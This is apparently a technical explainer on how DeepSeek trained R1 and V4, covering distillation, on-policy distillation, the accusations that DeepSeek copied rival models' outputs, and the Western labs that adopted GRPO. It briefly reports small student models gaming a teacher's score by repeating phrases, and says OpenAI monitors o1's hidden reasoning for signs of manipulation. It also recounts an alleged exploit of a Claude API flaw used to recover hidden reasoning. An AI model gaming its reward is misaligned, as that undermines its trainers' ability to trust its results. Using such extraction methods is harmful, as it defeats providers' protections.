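Some of the gain on open-ended requests may reflect the preferences of AI judges. V3 had compared answers for the reward model using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training resembled the test. But R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. In late January 2025, it tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for style.

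R1 never matched R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", and rewriting that reasoning may have hurt R1's performance. R1's training was also shorter, at about 80 hours compared with 198 for R1-Zero.

### The cost

DeepSeek puts the total at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour:

| Part | GPU-hours | Cost |
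|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The total excludes the cost of the base model, on which all the later training depends. All of this post-training took between 5% and 6% of the GPU time that DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3. The table also omits salaries and the preparatory experiments on smaller models, so it shows the cost of repeating a method that already works, which is less than the cost of developing it.

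### Small models trained on R1's data

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba and Meta, without any reinforcement learning. Most of the reasoning samples came from the intermediate model that preceded R1, although the fine-tuned models are known as the R1 distilled models.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
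| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1189 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1205 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1633 |

GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems, a third of what the smallest of these models managed.

DeepSeek then asked whether a small model could do as well by reinforcement learning alone. It compared its R1-Zero-style run on Qwen2.5-32B, which lasted more than 10,000 steps, with the distilled model built on the same base:

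| Benchmark | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single try | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Hu and colleagues got almost the same AIME score from that base model with PPO, so the direct run was not botched. Distillation also took far less compute, provided the teacher had already been trained. DeepSeek sensibly concludes that distillation is the economical way to make a small model good, but that progress past the best existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

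Distillation by fine-tuning on a stronger model's text was already routine when DeepSeek adopted it. DeepSeek contributed by publishing reasoning models that showed their full chain of thought, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden. This let anyone collect chains of thought as training data.

### DeepSeek-V4: specialists and one student

R1's final stage trained a single model on reasoning, general requests and safety together, so improving one area could make another worse. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces this mixed training entirely. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model for each field, using fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier models. It also trains specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by varying the length penalty and the space available for thinking.

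V4 also drops the kind of reward model that R1 and InstructGPT used, which outputs a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges answers against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a little human annotation and makes the scores very robust. However, a policy that grades its own answers can still miss its own mistakes.

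More than ten specialists then teach one final model through on-policy distillation:

1. The student writes its own answer to a question.
2. A specialist in that field reads the answer and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token.
3. The optimizer moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the specialist's.

If $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ a specialist and $w_i$ its weight, training minimizes

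$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's finished solutions gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and one early error can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, so the training corrects it in the situations it actually gets into. This method also gives each token its own feedback, which GRPO does not.

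On-policy distillation is mathematically close to the penalized reward in OpenAI's InstructGPT. It keeps only the KL term, $-\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, and replaces the reference model $\rho$ with a specialist. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes the method as a one-line change to a program that already has such a KL penalty.

Most implementations estimate the divergence between student and teacher using only the token the student chose. If the student gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "but" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6, each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is −0.56 for "so" and +0.69 for "but". The average over many samples is −0.18, the negative of the true divergence, but any one sample is far from it. V4 instead sums over the whole vocabulary at every position,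 because DeepSeek found that the one-token estimate was noisy and often destabilized training. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post on a separate study, also reports that the estimate is brittle on long tasks.

The exact sum takes a lot of memory. At 16 bits per number, storing 100,000 probabilities for each position of a 10,000-token answer takes 2 gigabytes, for one answer and one teacher. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities as needed during training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise in other software that uses less memory by keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens.

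DeepSeek says that this way of merging avoids the losses common in mixed reinforcement learning and parameter averaging, but its description of the method includes no measured comparison. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect the method to work. The study found that distillation succeeds when teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. Specialists from the same model family, each trained with its own reinforcement learning, should meet both conditions.

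### Where on-policy distillation came from

The idea of having an expert correct a learner's own attempts comes from research on imitation learning, including in robotics, and in particular from DAgger, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011. Two teams applied the idea to language models in June 2023.

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters on their own outputs, with a teacher of about 3 billion. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, the students improved roughly twice as much as with older kinds of distillation. The team compared the teacher's and student's whole probability distributions at each token, so V4's full-vocabulary calculation goes back to one of the earliest versions of the method. They also tried several divergence measures,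 found that the best one depended on the task, and showed how to combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

The other team, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, used the same direction of KL divergence in *MiniLLM* that V4 uses, known as reverse KL. It penalizes the student for writing text the teacher gives low probability, but does not require it to cover everything the teacher might write. This suits a small student that cannot imitate all of a large teacher's behaviour. Gu and colleagues optimized reverse KL with a policy gradient and ran into familiar problems. Small students learned to get high scores from the teacher by repeating phrases, and the objective favoured short answers. The team countered this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the sampling and correcting for length. Given these failures, Thinking Machines Lab's description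 of reverse KL as "unhackable" is too strong as a general rule.

Alibaba's Qwen team applied on-policy distillation to reasoning models in 2025. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from the Qwen3 report, reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from an existing teacher raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Later that year, Xiaomi used several specialist teachers at once to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which Lambert cites as the source of the multi-teacher version.

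On-policy distillation and the use of several teachers in V4 thus both come from earlier work. DeepSeek adapted the method by computing full-vocabulary divergences from more than ten very large teachers, which took considerable engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* credits Gu and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab for the technique. It does not cite Agarwal and colleagues, although Thinking Machines Lab lists their paper first among the work it extends.

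## What DeepSeek may owe to OpenAI's o1 and to the outputs of other companies' models

Published papers account for most parts of R1's training, but DeepSeek had two other possible sources. OpenAI had announced a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 came out. Several American companies also sold access to models whose answers a competitor could collect and train on. People arguing about R1 often conflate the two. Taking an idea from a competitor's announcement is normal in research, but training a rival model on a company's outputs usually breaks that company's terms of use.

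### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The main public account of o1 is OpenAI's post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024). It attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before each answer. Two graphs show this for AIME accuracy, with computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation.

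On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74.4% with one try per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Accuracy reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000 answers to each problem. OpenAI also described what o1 had learned to do, such as correcting its mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed. It included a few chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version, as illustrations.

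The post does not name the algorithm, describe the rewards and training questions, or specify whether o1 learned to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning. Users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it could not train that reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the reasoning.

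### The value of knowing that it works

DeepSeek had most of the necessary tools, including GRPO and pass-or-fail rewards, before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. But the DeepSeekMath experiment had used short answers, and DeepSeek had concluded from it that reinforcement learning did not extend what the model could do. OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek a strong reason to try again with much longer answers and much more training. Knowing that an approach works, even without knowing the exact method, helps a company a great deal when it is deciding how to use scarce GPUs.

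The dates fit this explanation. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model R1-Lite in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1. The January 2025 version of the R1 paper credited o1 with being first to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought, but the revised introduction omits this credit. The contributor notes in *DeepSeek-R1* credit Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding outcomes makes long chains of thought emerge. The notes give no date for this finding, so it is unclear from the public record whether it came before or after o1's announcement.

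DeepSeek does not seem to have known how OpenAI had trained o1. Many outside researchers guessed at the time that o1 relied on process rewards or tree search, and OpenAI's mention of a learned scoring function encouraged this guess. DeepSeek tried both techniques and gave them up. This looks more like searching for a method than copying one, although OpenAI did not disclose in its post whether o1 used either technique.

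In late January 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its R1 paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so his remark is good evidence that the two methods overlap, though he did not specify which ideas they shared. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek found those ideas independently, because Chen could not learn from the paper what DeepSeek's researchers had read, heard or collected.

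OpenAI published no method for o1, so o1 is not a published precedent for any step of R1's training. By this standard, DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero is new, even if OpenAI had privately done the same.

### OpenAI's accusations

In the same week as Chen's remark, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the underlying records.

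Of the specific accusations, this one best fits the timing of R1, which DeepSeek was developing that autumn. But large downloads show only that someone collected outputs, not whether the outputs went into R1, V3's ordinary post-training, or tests comparing the models.

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo on the matter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries, which hid where the requests came from. If accurate, this is evidence that DeepSeek's staff tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions, but it does not show what R1 learned from. In September 2026 OpenAI accused another company, Kimi's developer Moonshot, of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

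### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave more detail. The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges, around 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers there. It did not publish the records, and it has a stake in the matter because it competes with DeepSeek and argues in the post for export controls on advanced chips.

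Some of the requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This works even when the original chain of thought is hidden, because the person asking needs only the answer. The result is a plausible reconstruction and may omit the false starts that make real reasoning traces useful for training. Other requests asked Claude to act as a reward model by grading answers against a list of criteria, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form acceptable to Chinese censors.

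The post doesn't date DeepSeek's activity or name a DeepSeek model. Grading against criteria resembles the rewards that DeepSeek described for V3.2 in December 2025 more than R1's rule-based rewards, which suggests a model later than R1. The number of exchanges alone is weak evidence of how much they mattered. If each had become one training example, the 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning samples but many times the number its cold start needed.

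A second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes activity on a much larger scale, attributing 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. It says DeepSeek also exploited a flaw in Claude's API to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, by saving the API's reference to earlier reasoning, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text.

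That activity happened a year and a half after R1's release, so it cannot have contributed to R1. It makes the general suspicion more credible and shows that a company can sometimes extract reasoning that a provider intends to hide. There is no public evidence that anyone had extracted o1's hidden reasoning before R1 came out.

### The US government's list of models

The US government took up the accusations in 2026. In April the White House circulated a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by organizations based mainly in China, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). China's embassy called the White House's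 claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The embassy's denial, made on behalf of the Chinese government, contains no information about DeepSeek's training data.

The most direct accusation about R1 came in September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since at least late 2024 and used the results to train R1 and V3. The agencies say the campaign targeted reasoning, among other abilities, and list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

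Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025:

| Listed models | First available | Could they have contributed to the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | 2024, if this means GPT-4o mini | possibly |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Nano" | February to May 2025 | no |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | no |

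The last three models in the table came out after mid-2025, so the list does not fit the period the agencies give. "R1 and V3" may include the updated versions that DeepSeek released under the same names in March and May 2025, and some of the listed models were available in time for those. The agencies may well have unpublished evidence about the original R1, but their list is poor evidence about that model.

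GPT-4o could have supplied answers on many subjects, but it is an unlikely source of R1's mathematical ability because it did worse on AIME 2024 than R1-Zero did at the start of its reinforcement learning. The agencies' list does not include o1. Their list of the skills DeepSeek took includes legal tasks, creative writing, question answering and writing with chain-of-thought drafts, but not mathematics, which the same advisory lists for Moonshot. Material of the kind listed for DeepSeek would be more useful for the general part of a fine-tuning set than for R1's reasoning training.

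### Where outside text could have entered R1

R1's training offered several openings for text from other companies' models, but they were not equally important:

| Stage | What the model trained on | Possible outside contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3-Base | web pages and e-books | answers from other models that people had posted online |
| R1-Zero | its own answers | questions or reference answers written by another model |
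| Cold start | R1-Zero's solutions, partly rewritten | style, if an outside model did some of the rewriting |
| Large fine-tuning, reasoning | solutions by an intermediate version of R1 | none described |
| Large fine-tuning, general tasks | partly V3's fine-tuning data | anything already in V3's data |

The claim that DeepSeek copied its reasoning from a competitor is hardest to support for R1-Zero, because during reinforcement learning the model trained only on answers it had written itself, and a rule scored them. Anthropic notes that companies also use rivals' models to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, which would leave no trace in the trained model's style. DeepSeek describes its mathematics questions as exam and competition problems, which usually come with published answers.

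The later stages are less transparent. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3 translated and tidied the reasoning for the cold start, but calls the model that imitated the annotators' conversational style only "an LLM". It may also have been V3. For the general tasks, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. According to the V3 report, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote answers for such tasks and people checked them. Nobody outside the company can verify this, because DeepSeek released its models' weights but not the data.

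### DeepSeek's reply about V3-Base

DeepSeek answers the accusation about pre-training in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. It says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. Some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denies intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, and says that all the data in that phase came from web crawling.

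The cooldown matters because developers often save their best data for the end of pre-training, when it strongly influences the finished base model. A modest number of reasoning traces added then could prepare a model for reinforcement learning far better than the same traces scattered through the earlier data.

V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. If that date is right, the data contains nothing written by o1, and the model-generated answers in its web pages must have come from older models such as GPT-4. Those models usually wrote short solutions without long passages of self-correction. Their answers could have taught V3-Base to set out a solution step by step, but are unlikely to have taught it to reason like o1.

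R1-Zero's use of "wait" gives DeepSeek's account some further support. OLMo-3 learned the word from reasoning traces before any reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero almost never used it early in its run. A base model trained on many such traces would probably have used it from the beginning. However, Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in V3-Base. Because V3-Base is public, other researchers can measure these behaviors, but they cannot trace each one to its source.

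Soon after V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is popular but weak evidence that DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, because a model trained on web pages that included many ChatGPT conversations might do the same.

### The review in *Nature*

*Nature* published the revised R1 paper in September 2025, along with the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies. In the replies, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They again acknowledged that the base model had absorbed whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

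This denial is broader than the sentence about the cooldown, because it also covers R1's post-training. DeepSeek would be embarrassed if documents later contradicted it. But the referees assessed the manuscript and DeepSeek's answers, and did not audit the training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature* that it was impossible to be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's outputs, but thought that other laboratories' replications made it unlikely that the method needed those outputs.

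DeepSeek's statements also predate the 2026 accusations and don't answer them. DeepSeek could have trained R1 as it describes and still have distilled competitors' models for later products.

### A test on a model older than o1

The revised paper addresses contamination more directly with an experiment that the January version lacked. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero-style reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, the month before o1 came out. The base model therefore could not have been trained on o1's outputs, either deliberately or through web data.

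The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, or about 6.7 of the 30 problems, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o. That is respectable for a model of its size, and well above the score of any GPT-4o solutions it could have imitated. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve long reasoning even when the base model has never seen text written by o1.

The experiment is less informative about older models' outputs. Web text from 2023 and 2024 already included many answers by GPT-4, and Alibaba said that Qwen2-Math's pre-training data included mathematical text synthesized by its own Qwen2 models. Results from the Qwen family also call for caution, because Rulin Shao and colleagues raised the scores of the later Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The score of 22.3% is also far below R1-Zero's. Most importantly, Qwen2-Math-7B is not V3-Base, so the test supports DeepSeek's claim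 about the method but doesn't show what DeepSeek put into its base model.

### What copied outputs could explain

The suspicion of distillation was reasonable, because DeepSeek's own results show how well distillation works. A Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's solutions did far better than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. A laboratory with good reasoning traces could avoid much trial and error.

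Before R1, however, such traces were hard to get. OpenAI hid o1's, so customers could collect only a summary and a final answer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024, showed its full reasoning but scored only 50.0% on AIME. Traces from a model like that could have given DeepSeek's model a start without taking it to R1's level.

Copied outputs could more easily explain R1's style than its mathematical ability. Training on ChatGPT's answers influences how a model lays out an explanation, declines a request or describes itself, and even a small amount of fine-tuning data can change these habits. A similarity between R1's prose and an OpenAI model's would therefore be weak evidence of where R1's mathematical ability came from. R1's conversational reasoning is especially poor evidence because DeepSeek's annotators deliberately shaped it.

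The more serious possibility is that GPT-4's solutions in the pre-training data gave DeepSeek a stronger starting point. They may have raised V3-Base's success rate on difficult problems, and GRPO can learn only from groups that contain at least one correct answer. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out solutions the base model could already reach, as Yue and colleagues argue, some of the credit for those solutions might belong to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concedes that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from other models indirectly. How much this contributed is unknown, and the same would apply to almost any base model trained on the web after 2022, including those of American companies.

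The improvement during reinforcement learning is much harder to attribute to copying. Hu and colleagues obtained similar gains with a different base model, and the small models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained improved even though their pre-training data contained no web text. These experiments remove the main reason for thinking DeepSeek must have had secret help, which was that the published method seemed too simple to work. They don't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 only as described.

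A direct test would compare OpenAI's records of the suspicious requests from autumn 2024 with R1's 800,000 fine-tuning samples. Long identical passages would be strong evidence of copying. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published its part of this data.

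## Western laboratories that adopted GRPO and the R1 recipe

American and European laboratories have themselves documented most of what they later took from DeepSeek, while what DeepSeek took from American companies is partly in dispute. The best evidence is a laboratory's own report that names the method and gives its settings. Released code is also good evidence, although a training library shows what its users can run, not what any company ran for its products. Press accounts are the weakest evidence because they usually repeat a company's announcement and sometimes make it less precise.

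A laboratory can adopt one part of the R1 recipe without the others: the GRPO algorithm, the rule-based rewards, the sequence of stages, or R1's solutions as training data. Rule-based rewards are weak evidence that a laboratory borrowed from DeepSeek, because OpenAI, DeepMind, Salesforce and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had all published work with such rewards before R1. GRPO is easier to trace, because a laboratory that uses it normally says so and cites DeepSeek.

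### Eleven months with little notice

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but few Western groups used it before R1 came out in January 2025. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GRPO to train small language models to call software tools. It credits DeepSeek's 2024 paper with introducing the algorithm and the R1 paper with popularizing it.

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but the American company Hugging Face did not add a GRPO trainer to TRL, its open training library, until January 2025. TRL's developers had added RLOO in June 2024, four months after Cohere's paper on it. AI2 used PPO when it built Tülu 3 in November 2024. Alibaba adopted GRPO sooner, using it to train its Qwen2.5-Math models in September 2024.

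Nobody seems to have studied the reasons, but several are plausible. *DeepSeekMath* reported gains of about five percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek concluded that GRPO had not extended what the model could do. By 2024, many open projects had also replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model or any sampling during training. These projects would have had little use for a method that saved compute by replacing PPO's value model. R1 changed this by showing what long reinforcement learning could achieve, and the paper that people set out to copy used GRPO.

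### What each laboratory took

| Model and date of report | Algorithm | Reward for reasoning tasks | Source of reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SWE-RL (Meta, February 2025) | GRPO | similarity to a human developer's fix | none |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft, April 2025) | GRPO | known answers, adjusted for length | OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA, May 2025) | GRPO | known answers and format | R1 |
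| Magistral Medium (Mistral, June 2025) | GRPO without the KL penalty | known answers, tests, format, length and language | none |
| Olmo 3 Think (AI2, late 2025) | GRPO with several repairs | known answers, tests and checkable instructions | open models, including R1 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026) | not disclosed | various, including automated graders | open models, including Kimi K2.5 |

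### Meta: a rule for repairing software

Meta's researchers published *SWE-RL* (2025) about five weeks after R1 and presented it as extending DeepSeek's result from contest problems to real software engineering. Slow tests had held DeepSeek back in this area, but Meta's reward doesn't require running the code. The researchers collected records of changes to public projects, each with a description of the problem, the existing code and the developer's fix. The policy reads the description and the code, reasons, and proposes a fix. A program then scores the fix from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matches the developer's, or gives −1 if the answer has the wrong format.

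This reward is easy to compute but crude. It gives a low score to a correct fix written differently from the developer's, and a score of nearly 1 to a fix that differs by one wrong character. The trained model, which started from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, still solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The system generated hundreds of candidate fixes for each issue and used tests to choose one, so this is not a single-attempt result. The model also improved on tasks outside the training data, including mathematics, whereas a version that Meta had fine-tuned on worked solutions got worse on average.

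Meta trained on batches of 32 problems with 16 answers each, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not publish these numbers until September 2025, so Meta cannot have taken them from the R1 paper. Matching settings are weak evidence of copying, whether by Western laboratories from DeepSeek or by DeepSeek from earlier research.

### Microsoft and NVIDIA: learning from a teacher, then GRPO

According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning its 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model on long solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft chose prompts that were hard for Phi-4 but still within its reach. It then trained Phi-4-reasoning on mathematics problems with known answers, in a short stage of reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

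The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes that second stage. Microsoft ran GRPO for about 90 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 64 problems per step. This produced about 46,000 answers, under 1% of R1-Zero's number. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 62.9% to 78.0%. The fine-tuned model could already reason at length before this stage, so the result is not evidence that R1-Zero's run was longer than necessary.

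Microsoft also made the reward depend on the answer's length. A correct answer received between 0.5 and 1, with more for shorter answers. A wrong answer received between −1 and −0.5, with the lowest scores for short answers, to encourage the model to think longer about problems it was failing. Liu and colleagues had criticized GRPO's formula for having much the same effect by accident.

Another Microsoft team used R1 more directly, training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions, then on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@k on AIME 2024 rose substantially after training on the pairs and rose further after reinforcement learning. This is a small counterexample to the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, in which training improved single tries but not the range of solvable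 problems. The team also found its reinforcement learning method more stable than DAPO.

NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) follows the R1 pipeline more closely. The company started from Meta's Llama models, made them more efficient to run, fine-tuned them partly on R1's reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It applied GRPO for reasoning only to the largest model, Ultra (253 billion parameters). A language model checked whether each answer matched the reference, and NVIDIA removed questions that an earlier model had answered correctly at least three quarters of the time. Ultra reached 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1. Imitating R1 would probably not have been enough to surpass it. The reinforcement learning took about 140,000 GPU-hours, almost as many as the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together.

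Seven months later NVIDIA was still using GRPO. The company trained the smallest model in its next family on mathematics, programming, tool use and other tasks at the same time (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it says it uses this mixed training for the whole family and promises to release the software, the recipes and any data it has the right to distribute.

### AI2: the same rewards with a different algorithm

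AI2 is the clearest example of a lab that adopted verifiable rewards and GRPO separately. It had trained Tülu 3 on verifiable rewards with PPO. In February 2025 it released Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model whose last training stage kept the verifiable rewards but replaced PPO with GRPO. The new model did better on most benchmarks, but AI2 had also retuned the other settings, so the improvement doesn't show that GRPO was the better algorithm.

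By *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2 had also changed much of GRPO. Its version drops the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit, weights all tokens equally and omits the division by the standard deviation. It also replaces groups that carry no training signal and corrects for differences between the programs that generate text and those that train the model. Most of these changes come from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. AI2 kept the group average and OpenAI's clipped ratio.

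The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 72.5% on AIME 2025. AI2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the score rose to 78.1%. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than R1-Zero's whole run. AI2 released the data, code and intermediate models along with the final weights, which let Kou and colleagues trace the word "wait" through Olmo's training.

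### Hugging Face: Open-R1 and a public trainer

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training code or data. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Hugging Face planned to reproduce the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the complete pipeline.

The first part succeeded. The project collected about 350,000 reasoning traces from R1 and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Hugging Face's tests, the fine-tuned model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. This confirms that R1's outputs are enough to make a good small reasoning model, but it doesn't test how DeepSeek made R1. The project published no full-size reproduction of R1-Zero.

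Open-R1's data spread further than its models, and Mistral later used some of it. The GRPO trainer in TRL probably had an even wider effect, since anyone with a suitable GPU could run the algorithm without writing it from scratch. The trainer began with *DeepSeekMath*'s KL coefficient of 0.04, but later versions depart from DeepSeek's formula by leaving out the penalty by default and averaging over tokens as DAPO does.

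### Magistral: what Mistral kept and removed

The French company Mistral released its first two reasoning models in June 2025. *Magistral* (2025) calls DeepSeek's R1 paper "seminal" and credits it with crucial insights into the recipe. But Mistral wrote its own training software and trained the larger model, Magistral Medium, without reasoning examples from any other model.

| Part of GRPO | What Mistral did |
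|---|---|
| Mean reward of a group of answers as baseline | kept it |
| Clipped probability ratio | kept it, with an upper limit of 0.26 to 0.28 |
| KL penalty and reference model | removed both |
| Division by each answer's own length | divided by the total length of the group instead |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | divided by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch instead |
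| Groups whose answers all score the same | removed them from the batch |

Mistral dropped the KL penalty because the policy moved far from its starting point anyway, and keeping a reference model in memory to measure the distance was not worth the computation. Mistral credits Liu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and the DAPO team for the ideas behind its changes.

Normalizing advantages over a minibatch gives rare successes less extra weight than GRPO does. Suppose a minibatch has two groups of eight answers, one with a single correct answer and the other with four. Under GRPO, the single correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each correct answer in the other group gets 1.00. Under Mistral's method, both groups share a standard deviation of 0.42, and the advantages are 2.06 and 1.18. Mistral compared its method with GRPO's normalization and with no normalization, and found no significant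 difference in accuracy or answer length. Khatri and colleagues later found the same.

The change may matter more for secondary rewards. Mistral gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, another 0.9 if it was right, and a bonus of 0.1 if the question, reasoning and final answer were all in one language. If every answer in a group is right but half of them mix languages, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, which are 0.05 above and below the mean. If half the answers are right and all keep to one language, the rewards are 1.1 and 0.2, which are 0.45 above and below the mean. GRPO's division would turn the deviations in both groups into +1 and −1. With Mistral's division, the language bonus keeps about a ninth of the weight of correctness.

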